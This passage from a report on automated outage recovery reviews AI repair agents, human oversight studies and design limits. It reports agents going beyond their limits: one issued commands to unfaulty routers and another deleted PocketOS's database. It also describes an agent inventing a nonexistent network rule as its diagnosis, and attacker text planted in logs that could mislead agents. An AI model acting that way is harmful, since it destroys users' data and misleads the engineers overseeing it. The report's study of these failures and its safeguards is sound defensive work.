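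Another weakness of the severity rule is that it attributes every change in the score to the repair. If rising traffic worsens the score during an attempt, STRATUS may reverse a good repair. Its lock also applies only to its own agents, so an autoscaler or load balancer could still change the system at the same time.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 faults and 9 of ITBench's 18. It solved eight of the ITBench problems by restarting programs, which Chen and colleagues say may not work on faults that persist. They then removed parts of STRATUS's design and repeated the AIOpsLab test.

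| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after undoing the failed attempt | 9 | 13.5 minutes |
| Retries without undoing it | 3 | 20.4 minutes |
| One attempt only | 2 | 1.2 minutes |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first removed the effects of its last attempt. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs make the system progressively harder to save. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an agent worsen a failure over several rounds, but the evidence is indirect. They didn't measure how often the agent's actions did harm, and the agent may have failed partly because its own leftover changes confused it. The sample of thirteen problems is also small, although a difference of six is unlikely to be due to chance.

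### AOI: separating diagnosis from repair

AOI divides the work among four parts so that the one that plans can't change anything. The Observer decides what to do next without accessing the system directly. The Probe runs read-only commands, and the Executor makes changes from an approved list, sometimes after asking the Probe for a last check. The Compressor shortens the output before the Observer reads it.

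Yang and colleagues compared AOI with other agents that used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. AOI repaired 7 of AIOpsLab's 13 faults, STRATUS repaired 3, and AIOpsLab's own agent repaired 1. They credit the gate in front of AOI's Executor, which they say prevents the cascading failures that follow when an agent attempts a repair before finishing its diagnosis. They report seeing STRATUS corrupt the system's state in this way. If so, STRATUS's undo did not always restore the state as the proof assumes.

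Yang and colleagues don't report how many of these cascades occurred or how often either system took harmful actions. AOI also manages memory and summaries differently from STRATUS, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles.

AOI's headline result also needs some care, because it counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded. By that measure, AOI solved 66.3% of all 86 tasks with Qwen3-14B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The average run solved 38.6%. For repairs alone, the figures are 46.2% and 23.1%. Counting the best of five makes sense in a laboratory, where each run starts afresh, but on a live service the failed attempts would also have affected real users.

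Further training of the Observer raised the average score on 63 unfamiliar tasks from 33.7% to 42.9%, but the score for repairs stayed at 14.3%. The training did not change the Executor, which writes the repair commands.

### Deciding whether to act at all

Two later designs measure harm, or something close to it. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, assume that a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair. Their program therefore chooses among repairing, waiting for more evidence, doing nothing and escalating the problem to a person.

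For each possible repair, the program estimates the blast radius, the chance that the repair can't be reversed, and the uncertainty about its outcome. It measures uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagree. If any of these three risks exceeds its limit, the program rejects the repair, however likely it is to work. A single combined score would hide the difference in risk between restarting a database and clearing a cache, which might both have a 70% chance of success.

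Dai and colleagues ran Train Ticket, a model booking application made of 41 services, and injected 11 kinds of fault into one service at a time. The program learned from records of 1,664 such incidents, in which a simulated operator had chosen the actions. In one case, the payment service lost part of its network connection. A fixed *runbook*, a list that assigns a standard repair to each kind of fault, would have restarted the service and risked corrupting payments in progress. The program scored the restart at 0.59 for irreversibility, just over the limit of 0.55, and rejected it. It drained the connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds. The case doesn't show that the restart would have done damage.

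Across the tests, 11.2% of decisions led to what Dai and colleagues call a false remediation, a repair that fails or makes things worse. The rate was 18.3% for the runbook and 21.4% for a language model that acted without a safety check. These figures include failed repairs that did no harm, so the rates of harmful repairs are lower, but the study doesn't report them separately.

The improvement also depends heavily on escalating decisions to people. The program escalated 36.5% of decisions, so it carried out repairs in at most 63.5%. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, as the paper's formula implies, at least 17.6% of the repairs it carried out went wrong, which is barely better than the runbook. The method still did better than other learned methods when Dai and colleagues adjusted them all to escalate about 34% of decisions. Its rate was 11.4%, and the others had rates between 13.8%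 and 14.8%.

An operator can set a limit on the rate of false remediations, but the program sometimes exceeded it. With a 10% limit, the rate was 11.2%. With a 5% limit, it was 7.8%, even though the program escalated nearly half of all decisions.

More worryingly, the program escalates a smaller share of decisions to engineers as their workload grows, to spare them when they are busy. It escalated 27.8% of decisions at a workload of 0.5 on the study's scale, but only 2.8% at 0.8. Engineers are busiest during a large outage, when a mistaken repair can do the most damage. The limits on risk would still apply then, but the program would make almost every remaining decision alone.

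### GuardedAct: rehearsing the repair

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested a design called GuardedAct that tries each repair on a simplified copy of the application first. A language model proposes repairs of five permitted types, such as restarting a service or returning to an earlier configuration. The copy replays the last five minutes of telemetry and simulates the next 60 seconds. From this, GuardedAct calculates the blast radius *B*, which counts the services that would suffer, giving more weight to those with more traffic and to those that would suffer for longer. It then calculates its confidence that the repair is safe to reverse:

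confidence = 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for that incident, and *r* is a fixed score for how easily a repair of that type can be undone, such as 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart. By default, GuardedAct carries out a repair if confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

The formula can approve dangerous repairs in two ways. Returning to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.9, so it passes even if the rehearsal shows harm to every service. And because each repair is scored only relative to the others on the list, a restart passes whenever its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest on the list. If all the proposals are dangerous, the less dangerous ones can still pass.

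Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a model social network running as 30 program copies, and ran 100 trials of each. GuardedAct restored service in 87.4% of trials, compared with 64% for the same language model acting directly. The table lists its harm figures alongside those of Dai and colleagues.

| Study and measure | Fixed runbook | Language model acting directly | With the safety layer | Left to people |
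|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: repairs that failed or made things worse | 18.3% | 21.4% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Cai and colleagues: healthy services that got worse after the repair | 19.8% | 25.6% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

In both studies the runbook did a lot of harm, though somewhat less than the unchecked language model. In Cai and colleagues' trials, limiting the model to the five permitted types of repair, without rehearsal, reduced the harm from 25.6% to 14.2%. That was more than half of the total improvement, and it required no human time.

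The worst results came from a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps taking more memory. The unchecked model made the failure worse by restarting the leaking service, because the disruption spread through three downstream services that had been working. The size of the effect is unclear, because Cai and colleagues give a harm rate of 35% for this fault and define the rate as a share of healthy services, but three services would be only about a tenth of the application.

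GuardedAct's recoveries took 61 seconds on average, about nine seconds longer than those of the version without rehearsal. The rehearsal itself took eight of those nine seconds. The average evidently excludes the time people would need to review 35% of the repairs. The language model was roughly as capable as GPT-4, well behind current models.

Experiments on computer networks are smaller, and their results are mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) reports that language models repairing faulty network settings "frequently introduce regressions", meaning they break something that had worked. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), an agent fixed the fault in all nine trials, but each time it sent commands to all three routers even though only one was faulty. Agents in the pilot study *ANI-Gamut* (2026)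 gave up on tasks rather than damage neighbouring systems, but the network kept customers strictly apart, which limited the damage an agent could do. The study also ran only four trials with faults at each level of access, and four harmless trials are compatible with harm in up to half of all attempts.

### A run that treated the wrong fault

In one run that Clark and colleagues recorded, an agent left a self-sustaining failure untouched. The researchers had set the application's programs to clear discarded data from memory far too often and had also limited their capacity, which produced the garbage collection loop described in the theory section. To end the loop, the agent needed to raise the capacity limit and restart the programs.

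The agent began with the traces. They showed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front page and the service that supplies user profiles, although the profile service took only microseconds to answer. The agent concluded that the delay must be in the network. That was reasonable, but a program that pauses to clear its memory would probably produce the same gap, because it can't pick up requests during the pause.

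The agent then went well beyond its evidence and reported that somebody had added a rule that delayed network traffic by about 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, but the agent proposed repairs to it. It never looked at the memory setting or restarted the programs, so the loop continued.

In this run the agent prolonged the failure only by failing to end it, which the report's definition doesn't count as amplification. Similar mistakes could do damage elsewhere. In other runs, agents mistook a program's low memory limit for the cause and raised it. This had no effect on the real fault, but on a crowded machine the extra memory might come from programs that were working.

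Clark and colleagues found that all the agents they tested treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause and interpreted later evidence to fit it. In one test, someone had set an invalid database password. An agent several times mentioned the command that sets passwords but still blamed a lack of memory.

The agents also did poorly on retry storms. In one problem, each request has 50 milliseconds to succeed and can be retried 30 times, and the processors slow down briefly while 3,000 requests arrive per second. On problems like this, agents usually found the bad setting but never worked out how it interacted with the capacity shortage. They sometimes ended the overload anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services.

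### When the telemetry is false

All these agents depend on telemetry, and a broken sensor or a missing log can mislead them just as it misleads a fixed rule. Agents have another weakness because they read text. Logs often contain text from outside the system, such as a search term or the name of a user's browser. An attacker could use such a field to plant a false explanation of an error, and an agent looking for the cause might accept it as evidence. A fixed rule that only counts errors would ignore the text.

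Dai and colleagues replaced some diagnoses with random ones to test the effect of bad information, though not of an attack. When 30% were random, their program's rate of false remediations rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. The limits on blast radius and reversibility still blocked some dangerous repairs, because those risks don't depend entirely on the diagnosis.

Using a second language model to check the first may not help much. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* reports an experiment in which checkers examined files of evidence that a network task was complete. Two checkers based on language models accepted all six sound files, but also all 24 files that the researchers had altered. A checker that followed fixed rules rejected all 24. Its rules presumably covered those defects, so it might miss others, but engineers can read the rules to see which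 defects they cover.

### What carries over to production

Comparisons within an experiment are the results most likely to hold elsewhere. Undoing a failed repair before trying again should help large services as well as small ones, at least where the repair can be undone. Agents' tendency to stop at the first anomaly is probably more harmful in production, where there are more anomalies.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Kuaishou's service has more than 200,000 programs, while the harm studies used applications with 41 services and 30 program copies. Every trial in those two studies began with a single real fault, whereas an agent on a live service would also face false alarms and several faults at once. Most evidence in the wider field also comes from laboratories. Of the studies of reliability and scaling whose setting Balasubramanian could determine, only 15.8% used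 production data or live deployments.

Dai and colleagues looked for effects on other services within 60 seconds of a repair, and GuardedAct's rehearsal also covers 60 seconds. Harm can take much longer to appear, as it did at AWS in October 2025, when load balancers began to remove working servers about three hours after the database came back.

The biggest difference between these experiments and production is that in production other automated systems react to a repair. Neither harm study describes an autoscaler or failover system responding to the agent's repairs. Dai and colleagues also ran each action in a separate copy of the application and fully reset it afterwards, so one bad repair could not make the next one harder.

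## Human supervision: what studies and incident timelines show

Both harm studies in the previous section left about a third of decisions to people, but their results don't show how well or quickly people would make those decisions. In a real outage, a person has to choose the right action before the damage is done.

### Failure speed and diagnosis time

During Microsoft's outage, engineers took more than eight hours after a high-priority alert to find that competing processes were blocking connections, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine that obtained the preliminary report. By the time they knew why the load was so high, most of the collapse was over and there was little left to protect in the region where the failure began.

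Isolated servers had begun to fail in some regions after the Teams traffic moved, hours before the alert. But a few servers fail every day in a service of that size, so these early signs of trouble probably looked ordinary.

The table compares this outage with others described earlier.

| Incident | How fast the damage spread | How long people took |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft gateways, November 2026 | Over 80% of North American servers in under 2 hours | 3 hours to learn that missing servers had raised the load |
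| AWS database addresses, October 2025 | All at once | 50 minutes to trace the fault to DNS |
| AWS load balancers, October 2025 | Working machines left and returned for hours | About 4 hours from the first errors to switching off failover |
| Cloudflare prefixes, February 2026 | A quarter in 50 minutes | 50 minutes to stop the program |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | All of it in 9 seconds | No chance to step in |

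Cloudflare's engineers weren't especially quick, but their program worked slowly enough for them to save most of the prefixes.

Engineers can sometimes stop harmful automation before they have fully repaired the fault that triggered it. AWS, for example, switched off failover while network settings were still arriving late. But engineers must first know which program is doing the damage, and that is hard to find out when the outage has also cut off their monitoring, as happened at AWS in December 2021.

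### A time budget

A person can prevent a collapse only if

loss rate × response time < spare capacity

Spare capacity is the share of servers that a service can lose before the rest are overloaded. Response time runs from the loss of the first server until a person's action takes effect, including the time needed to notice the problem, understand it and apply a fix.

The example in the theory section has 100 servers running at 70% of capacity, so it can lose 30. If people take 20 minutes to respond, automation can remove at most 1.5 servers a minute (30/20) without running out of spares before they act. At 5 servers a minute, the spares would run out in six minutes. If 14 servers were already out, roughly the share missing from Microsoft's gateway, only 16 would be spare and the limit would fall to 0.8 servers a minute.

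Microsoft's gateway lost at least 0.67% of its North American servers a minute on average. With 30% spare capacity, it could have survived that rate if engineers had responded within 20 minutes. With a three-hour response, the same spare capacity would have covered a loss of only 0.17% a minute. Microsoft hasn't published its actual spare capacity, but no amount would have been enough, because at 0.67% a minute every server would be lost in less than three hours. On these figures, the slow diagnosis mattered at least as much as the speed of the failure.

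Losses speed up in a cascade, so a budget based on the average rate of loss is too large. A cautious engineer would use the fastest rate expected. The budget doesn't help when a command would destroy the only copy of something, because a person has to act before the command runs.

### Why people are slow to take over

Response times are long partly because automation leaves people badly prepared for its failures. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including emergencies that nobody foresaw. But people learn to control a process by controlling it, so their skills fade once software does the work. They then have to take over when something is wrong and they need more skill than usual.

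They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant's behavior. An engineer woken by an alert has to build that picture while the failure spreads. In the example above, if this step alone took 15 to 30 minutes, losses could be no faster than 1% to 2% a minute.

People can't reliably supervise automation by watching it continuously. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but somebody must notice when an alarm fails, as Cloudsoft's did when it never went off. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In the example of the 100 servers, users notice nothing during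 the first 30 failures.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research and reported no experiment of her own, but later researchers tested parts of her argument. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Their grasp of the situation depended partly on how much control they had kept, and those with a poorer grasp took longer to decide when the system failed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports on 30 people who did a simulated control task with different amounts of automation. They recovered less well from failures when the software had been carrying out the actions for them.

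A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments. It ranked the versions of each task from least to most automated and correlated this order with people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. In the experiments where the versions ranged from automation that presented information to automation that chose the action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90.

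The last figure seems to rest on only two experiments. The correlations are also based on whether differences were statistically significant, not on how large they were, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how many minutes would be lost in a takeover.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and those four showed little sign of the pattern. In their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, more automation went with better awareness of the situation. However, only one of the four experiments, on air traffic controllers, measured how well people took over from the automation. It found no effect, but a single experiment is weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

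On-call engineers are experts too, and they handle alerts often, which Bainbridge thought would keep operators in practice. But they get much less practice with the collapse of a whole region. When AWS's lease manager got stuck, its engineers had no established procedure for dealing with it.

### Approving each action

When software waits for a person to approve each action, the person doesn't have to act faster than the failure develops, but harmful requests can be hard to recognise. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent doing office work. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set, but often only because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file containing data that the user had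 said not to send.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

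More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it is less certain because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Grigorev made the same kind of mistake with `terraform destroy`, whose effect depended on a file the agent had unpacked earlier.

These volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half the requests were harmful. Someone supervising a real agent sees far more requests, nearly all of them harmless, and so is likely to pay less attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time (*approval fatigue*), clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes, but does not test, that developers review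 less closely as requests pile up in a session.

Fatigue also leads people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, people approve 93% of requests from Anthropic's Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine.

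Consulting people more often doesn't necessarily make repairs safer either. When Dai and colleagues tested their program with a fixed threshold for consulting people, it escalated 43.8% of decisions instead of 36.5%, but 12.4% of decisions led to a failed or harmful repair, up from 11.2%. This shows that it matters which cases a program escalates. Because the operators were simulated, it doesn't show how well people would handle those cases.

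### Supervising with the power to stop

People who work with AI agents often move from approving steps to watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic studied millions of interactions and found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. This suggests that they are still paying attention. It doesn't show that they interrupt in time, because a count of interruptions leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed.

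*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some developers supervise other agents or do unrelated work instead of watching an agent while it runs. This is sensible when the agent is writing code that someone will review later, but an agent repairing a live service can cause damage before anyone checks on it.

Better displays may help people find errors without helping them judge what they have missed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with an improved record of its actions, by about 0.65 standard deviations. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the improved record that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The sample is tiny, but the second result would be worrying in an outage, because a confident engineer has less reason to keep looking.

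The incidents support this role when damage builds up gradually and the person can see it, as at Cloudflare but not at PocketOS.

### Setting limits in advance

A limit set in advance takes effect at the speed of the software, without waiting for a person to respond. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already begin their oversight as early as configuration and planning, before the agent acts.

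The best experimental support for restricting what automated systems can do comes from Cai and colleagues' repair trials, where limiting a language model to five types of repair cut harm to healthy services by almost half. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have worked even without human supervision.

The results of one experiment seem to conflict with this evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some set rules beforehand of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage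 points less of the overreach than those who decided on each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer.

The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. This is good evidence that people avoid setting firm limits when they can postpone the choice, but only weak evidence that such limits don't work.

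A firm limit can also block a repair that the service needs. In Slack's 2021 outage, an AWS quota helped prevent new servers from becoming ready when Slack was short of them.

### The case against waiting for consent

People make outages worse too. Facebook's engineers disconnected its backbone with a mistaken command in 2021, and Amazon's engineers cut off their own storage machines in 2011. At Microsoft, more than five hours of human effort had achieved little by 22:00 on the first day. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) call managing cloud equipment by hand tedious and error-prone, but their own early agents completed at most two thirds of the update tasks.

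Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She also warned that an operator who is out of practice can overcorrect and make a process oscillate, much as an autoscaler does when its readings are delayed.

Human approval also slows recovery. People with a full history took a median of 39 seconds to decide in Hossain and colleagues' study, while GuardedAct's automatic recoveries took 61 seconds from start to finish. Waiting for approval at that speed would have lengthened such a recovery by more than half, even with a person already at the screen.

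The trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose waiting adds *W* minutes of outage to every repair, a proposed repair is harmful with probability *p*, a harmful repair causes *H* minutes of outage, and the reviewer rejects a share *q* of harmful repairs. If we ignore good repairs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, approval reduces total downtime only if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *W*

Suppose one failover in 1,000 causes a ten-hour outage, a reviewer catches half of the bad ones, and each approval takes five minutes. Requiring approval would then prevent an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 600 = 0.3 minutes of outage per failover but add five minutes of delay, so it would do more harm than good. Approval is worth requiring before deleting an apparently unused database, even if the reviewer seldom catches a mistake, because users lose nothing while the request waits.

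Human approval of failovers can become worthwhile during a large outage, when servers fail together and health checks give misleading results. If one failover in 50 is harmful, approval saves six minutes for every five it adds. But the requests also arrive in bulk during such an outage, and a reviewer who needs 39 seconds for each one would take almost 11 hours to review a thousand.

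## Design: limits on automated action and points where people decide

Nobody can review a thousand failovers individually during an outage, so engineers have to build most limits on automated recovery into the software beforehand. This leaves people free to make the few decisions that can wait. Each limit interrupts a particular mechanism by which recovery can make a failure worse, and nearly all of the limits have drawbacks during normal operation.

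### Repeated requests

A client that uses *backoff* waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, four and eight. Engineers usually add a random amount to each wait so that clients that failed together don't all retry at the same time. The evidence for backoff comes mostly from outages where it was missing or inadequate. In June 2025, Google's programs restarted without backoff, and in AWS's overload of December 2021, a defect made the waits too short.

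Backoff helps less when new users keep arriving. In the retry storm described in the theory section, 700 people send a request each second and each retries once. If they wait ten seconds before retrying instead of one, the retries start later but soon reach 700 per second again, so the total is still 1,400 requests per second. The longer wait helps only if the service recovers in the meantime. Backoff can also delay reconnection, because a client whose wait has grown to five minutes can stay disconnected for that long after the service is back.

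A *retry budget* limits the number of retries directly. If a client program may send one retry for every ten new requests, the 700 requests can become at most 770, which is within the service's capacity of 1,000. If retries are the only loop, the safe load rises from 500 to 1,000/1.1, or about 909, without adding servers. With the same budget at three layers, the load can grow to at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, times its original level, so the database can safely run at 75% of capacity, compared with under 2% when each layer could make four attempts.

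With a retry budget, more user requests fail during small faults. Suppose a fifth of all attempts fail at random. If every client may retry once, 16 of the 20 failures in each 100 requests succeed on the second attempt, and four requests still fail. If the budget allows only ten retries, eight succeed and 12 requests still fail. A company also can't impose a budget on software its customers wrote.

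A *circuit breaker* stops a client's calls to a service once too many have failed. After a set time it lets a few trial calls through, and if they succeed, normal traffic resumes. The pause gives the overloaded service time to clear its queue. Engineers have had to stop traffic by hand, as when Facebook shut its site down in 2010 to let its database recover. But a breaker can make a failure worse. If a database is spread over ten machines and one fails, about a tenth of the calls fail, and a breaker set to trip at 10% will also block calls to the nine working machines.

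*Load shedding* protects a server from overload by rejecting requests it can't answer in time. In the same example, capacity has fallen to 600 requests per second and clients give up after three seconds. With an unlimited queue, the server soon answers no requests in time. If it instead queues at most 600 requests and rejects the rest, it answers 600 per second, each within about a second, assuming that rejecting a request takes almost no work.

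Limiting incoming work by queue length is better than setting a fixed limit on requests per second, because the queue grows whenever work arrives faster than the system can do it, even if the system has slowed down. AWS says in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) that it will limit work this way in the system that had fallen behind on network settings.

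Shedding load turns away real customers. AWS's engineers limited requests to EC2 during the outage, and many customers who tried to start machines got a limit-exceeded error. The last backlog had cleared by 17:36 UTC, when new machines were getting their network settings at normal speed. The engineers began relaxing the limits at 18:23 and had removed them by 20:50, so some restrictions remained for about three hours after the backlog cleared. The delay was probably sensible, since the engineers had already seen one system's recovery overload the next.

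Returning servers need protection too. After Microsoft's gateway servers failed repeatedly under waiting traffic, engineers updated them in groups and restored the traffic gradually, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. This worked, but the update also removed the defect, so it's hard to say how much the gradual return contributed. Software can also restore traffic gradually, by giving a restarted server a tenth of its normal share and adding another tenth each minute. If the whole service restarts at once, though, users get half of its capacity, on average, for the first nine minutes.

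### Mass removal of servers

A cap on removals gives people time to notice a mistake. Under the time budget in the previous section, a service with 30 spare servers could lose 1.5 a minute, so its owner might let automation remove one a minute. AWS is adding such a limit to its load balancers, a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity each one can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. AWS doesn't give the figure.

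The cap does harm when the servers really are dead. If a rack of 20 servers loses power in a service of 100, about a fifth of requests go to dead servers at first, and the last dead server is removed only after 20 minutes. Many of the failed requests will succeed when retried, which is one reason not to cut retries to zero.

A minimum server count limits the total number of removals, which a cap on the rate of removals doesn't do if the fault lasts for hours. The service with 100 servers needs 70 to carry its load, so its owner might forbid automation from going below 80. Somebody has to keep that minimum up to date, because if traffic grows by a fifth, the service needs 84 servers and a minimum of 80 is too low.

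A recovery system can also stop relying on health checks when most servers fail them at once. Suppose eight of ten servers fail their checks in the same minute. If each server were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, eight or more would be down together about once in 200 trillion checks. Something they share has almost certainly gone wrong. It may be a power failure that stopped all eight, or a slow database that made the check time out on servers that still work.

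The checks can't distinguish these cases, but the load balancer can still choose sensibly by comparing how many requests would succeed per second.

| | Send traffic only to the two servers that pass | Send traffic to all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The eight servers still work | 200 | 600 |
| The eight servers are down | 200 | 120 |

Trusting the checks when they are wrong loses 400 successful requests per second, while distrusting them when they are right loses 80. If *q* is the probability that the eight servers still work, sending traffic to all ten is better on average when 400*q* > 80(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one sixth. The table's figures also hold only if the two remaining servers can reject excess requests using little capacity. If they would crash under 300 requests each, sending traffic to all ten is better in both cases.

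The right threshold depends on the load. A rule that takes effect when fewer than half the servers pass would not act if five passed, even though each would get 120 requests and be overloaded. At this level of traffic, the rule should take effect when fewer than six pass.

Slack's load balancers had a setting like this, and it helped in January 2021. The AWS and Facebook outages showed that it works only if the software can compare a whole group of servers and most of them fail together. It is also the wrong rule where a faulty server gives wrong answers, such as an old bank balance, because users may be better off with no answer.

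Cloudflare made a similar choice for each part of its network in "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme it completed in 2026 after two global outages in late 2025. When a program receives a configuration it can't read, it now keeps using the last one that worked, where possible. Otherwise, it either lets traffic through without the missing feature ("fail open") or blocks the traffic ("fail close"), whichever Cloudflare's engineers judged less harmful. The November 2025 outage began with a faulty data file for Cloudflare's bot-detection software. Under the new rule, the software would keep using the old file, or at worst let bots through while customers' websites stayed up.

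These rules would not have prevented the failure of Microsoft's gateway, because its servers really had stopped and the danger came from where their traffic went next. Microsoft plans to divide the gateway into separate pools for different services, so that a surge in one can't use up another's servers, according to *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Separate pools cost more because they can't share spare servers. If email needs 60 servers in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and meetings need the reverse, one shared pool needs 90 servers, while two separate pools need 120 in total.

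### Autoscalers

A *cooldown* makes the autoscaler wait after each change. If the wait is at least as long as a new server takes to start, every reading includes the effect of the previous order, which removes the delay that caused the swings in the theory section. However, a cooldown also slows the response to a big surge. The service whose traffic tripled needed three rounds to go from 10 servers to 49, and with a five-minute cooldown, the third order would come ten minutes after the first.

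Owners can limit removals more strictly than additions, because an unneeded server costs a little money, while a missing one makes users' requests fail. In the theory section's example, a slow database led an autoscaler to remove half its servers, which left the rest with 120% of the load they could handle. If the autoscaler starts with 100 servers and may remove only 10% every five minutes, it still has 66 after 20 minutes, and they run at 91% of capacity once the database recovers. The same limit means that a normal evening reduction from 100 servers to 40 takes about 45 minutes, and the owner pays for the extra servers in the meantime.

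Khilji and colleagues' simulations support delaying removals and ignoring small errors, although they don't separate the effects of the two measures.

Spare capacity that is already running is available without any action by an autoscaler. During the AWS outage of 2025, customers with enough machines already running didn't need the broken part of EC2. To survive the loss of one zone, a service spread over three zones needs 50% more servers than its load requires, and a service spread over six needs 20% more. Microsoft also plans to add gateway capacity. More servers would have kept the load on each one further below the level that triggered the July defect, but a later peak could still have triggered it.

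### Destructive repairs

Narrow permissions are the simplest protection against a repair agent that deletes the wrong thing, because they work no matter why the agent tries to delete it. A limited token, for example, would have saved PocketOS's database. But narrow permissions also prevent the agent from carrying out repairs nobody foresaw, so a person has to do them, perhaps at night.

GuardedAct tested each repair on a simulated copy of the system. Companies more often try a change on a small part of the real system. Cloudflare built Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration changes step by step, monitors the effect and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Before that, many such changes reached its whole network instantly. Cloudflare has also split the system that runs customers' programs into separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes go to free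 customers first. Gradual releases can still be frequent, as Cloudflare released changes to this system more than 50 times in one week.

This catches defects that show up quickly, such as a file that crashes every program that reads it. It would probably have missed the Microsoft defect, which stayed hidden for months even though that fix also spread gradually. IT之家 reports that Microsoft now plans to include its newest many-core servers and more realistic traffic in its load tests, which is a more direct way to catch such defects.

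Gradual release also delays urgent repairs. In a separate Microsoft incident, an urgent fix took five or six days to roll out worldwide, according to a memo described by IBTimes UK. The company wants to deploy urgent security fixes everywhere within an hour of detecting a problem. It will be hard to do that and still watch each stage long enough to learn anything.

Reversible steps, such as STRATUS's undo and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, help after a mistake. During a deletion delay, the owner pays to store data nobody wants, and the delay does not protect the data if the agent that deleted it can also permanently erase it.

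Operators should therefore keep backups in an account that the agent has no credentials for, and ideally nobody should be able to delete them before a fixed date. PocketOS and Grigorev both got their data back because their hosting companies had kept copies out of the agent's reach. Neither had arranged this, and others should not rely on it. Recovery can be slow even with a good backup; Grigorev's restore took 24 hours.

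A limit on attempts stops an agent or a restart program from repeating a repair that isn't working. Suppose the agent's diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success if the diagnosis is right and no chance if it is wrong. After three failures, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong has risen from 20% to 67%, and a fourth attempt has only a 17% chance of working, so it makes more sense to call an engineer.

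The software should count repair attempts across the whole service as well as for each machine. In 2012, Azure's recovery system did its damage by shutting down each physical server only once, so a limit of three attempts per server would never have taken effect. A limit on how many servers the system could declare broken in an hour would have.

### Decisions left to people

Requiring a person's approval makes sense when waiting does users little harm or when the action can't be undone. Moving traffic away from one dead server meets neither condition, so software should do it without approval, within a set limit.

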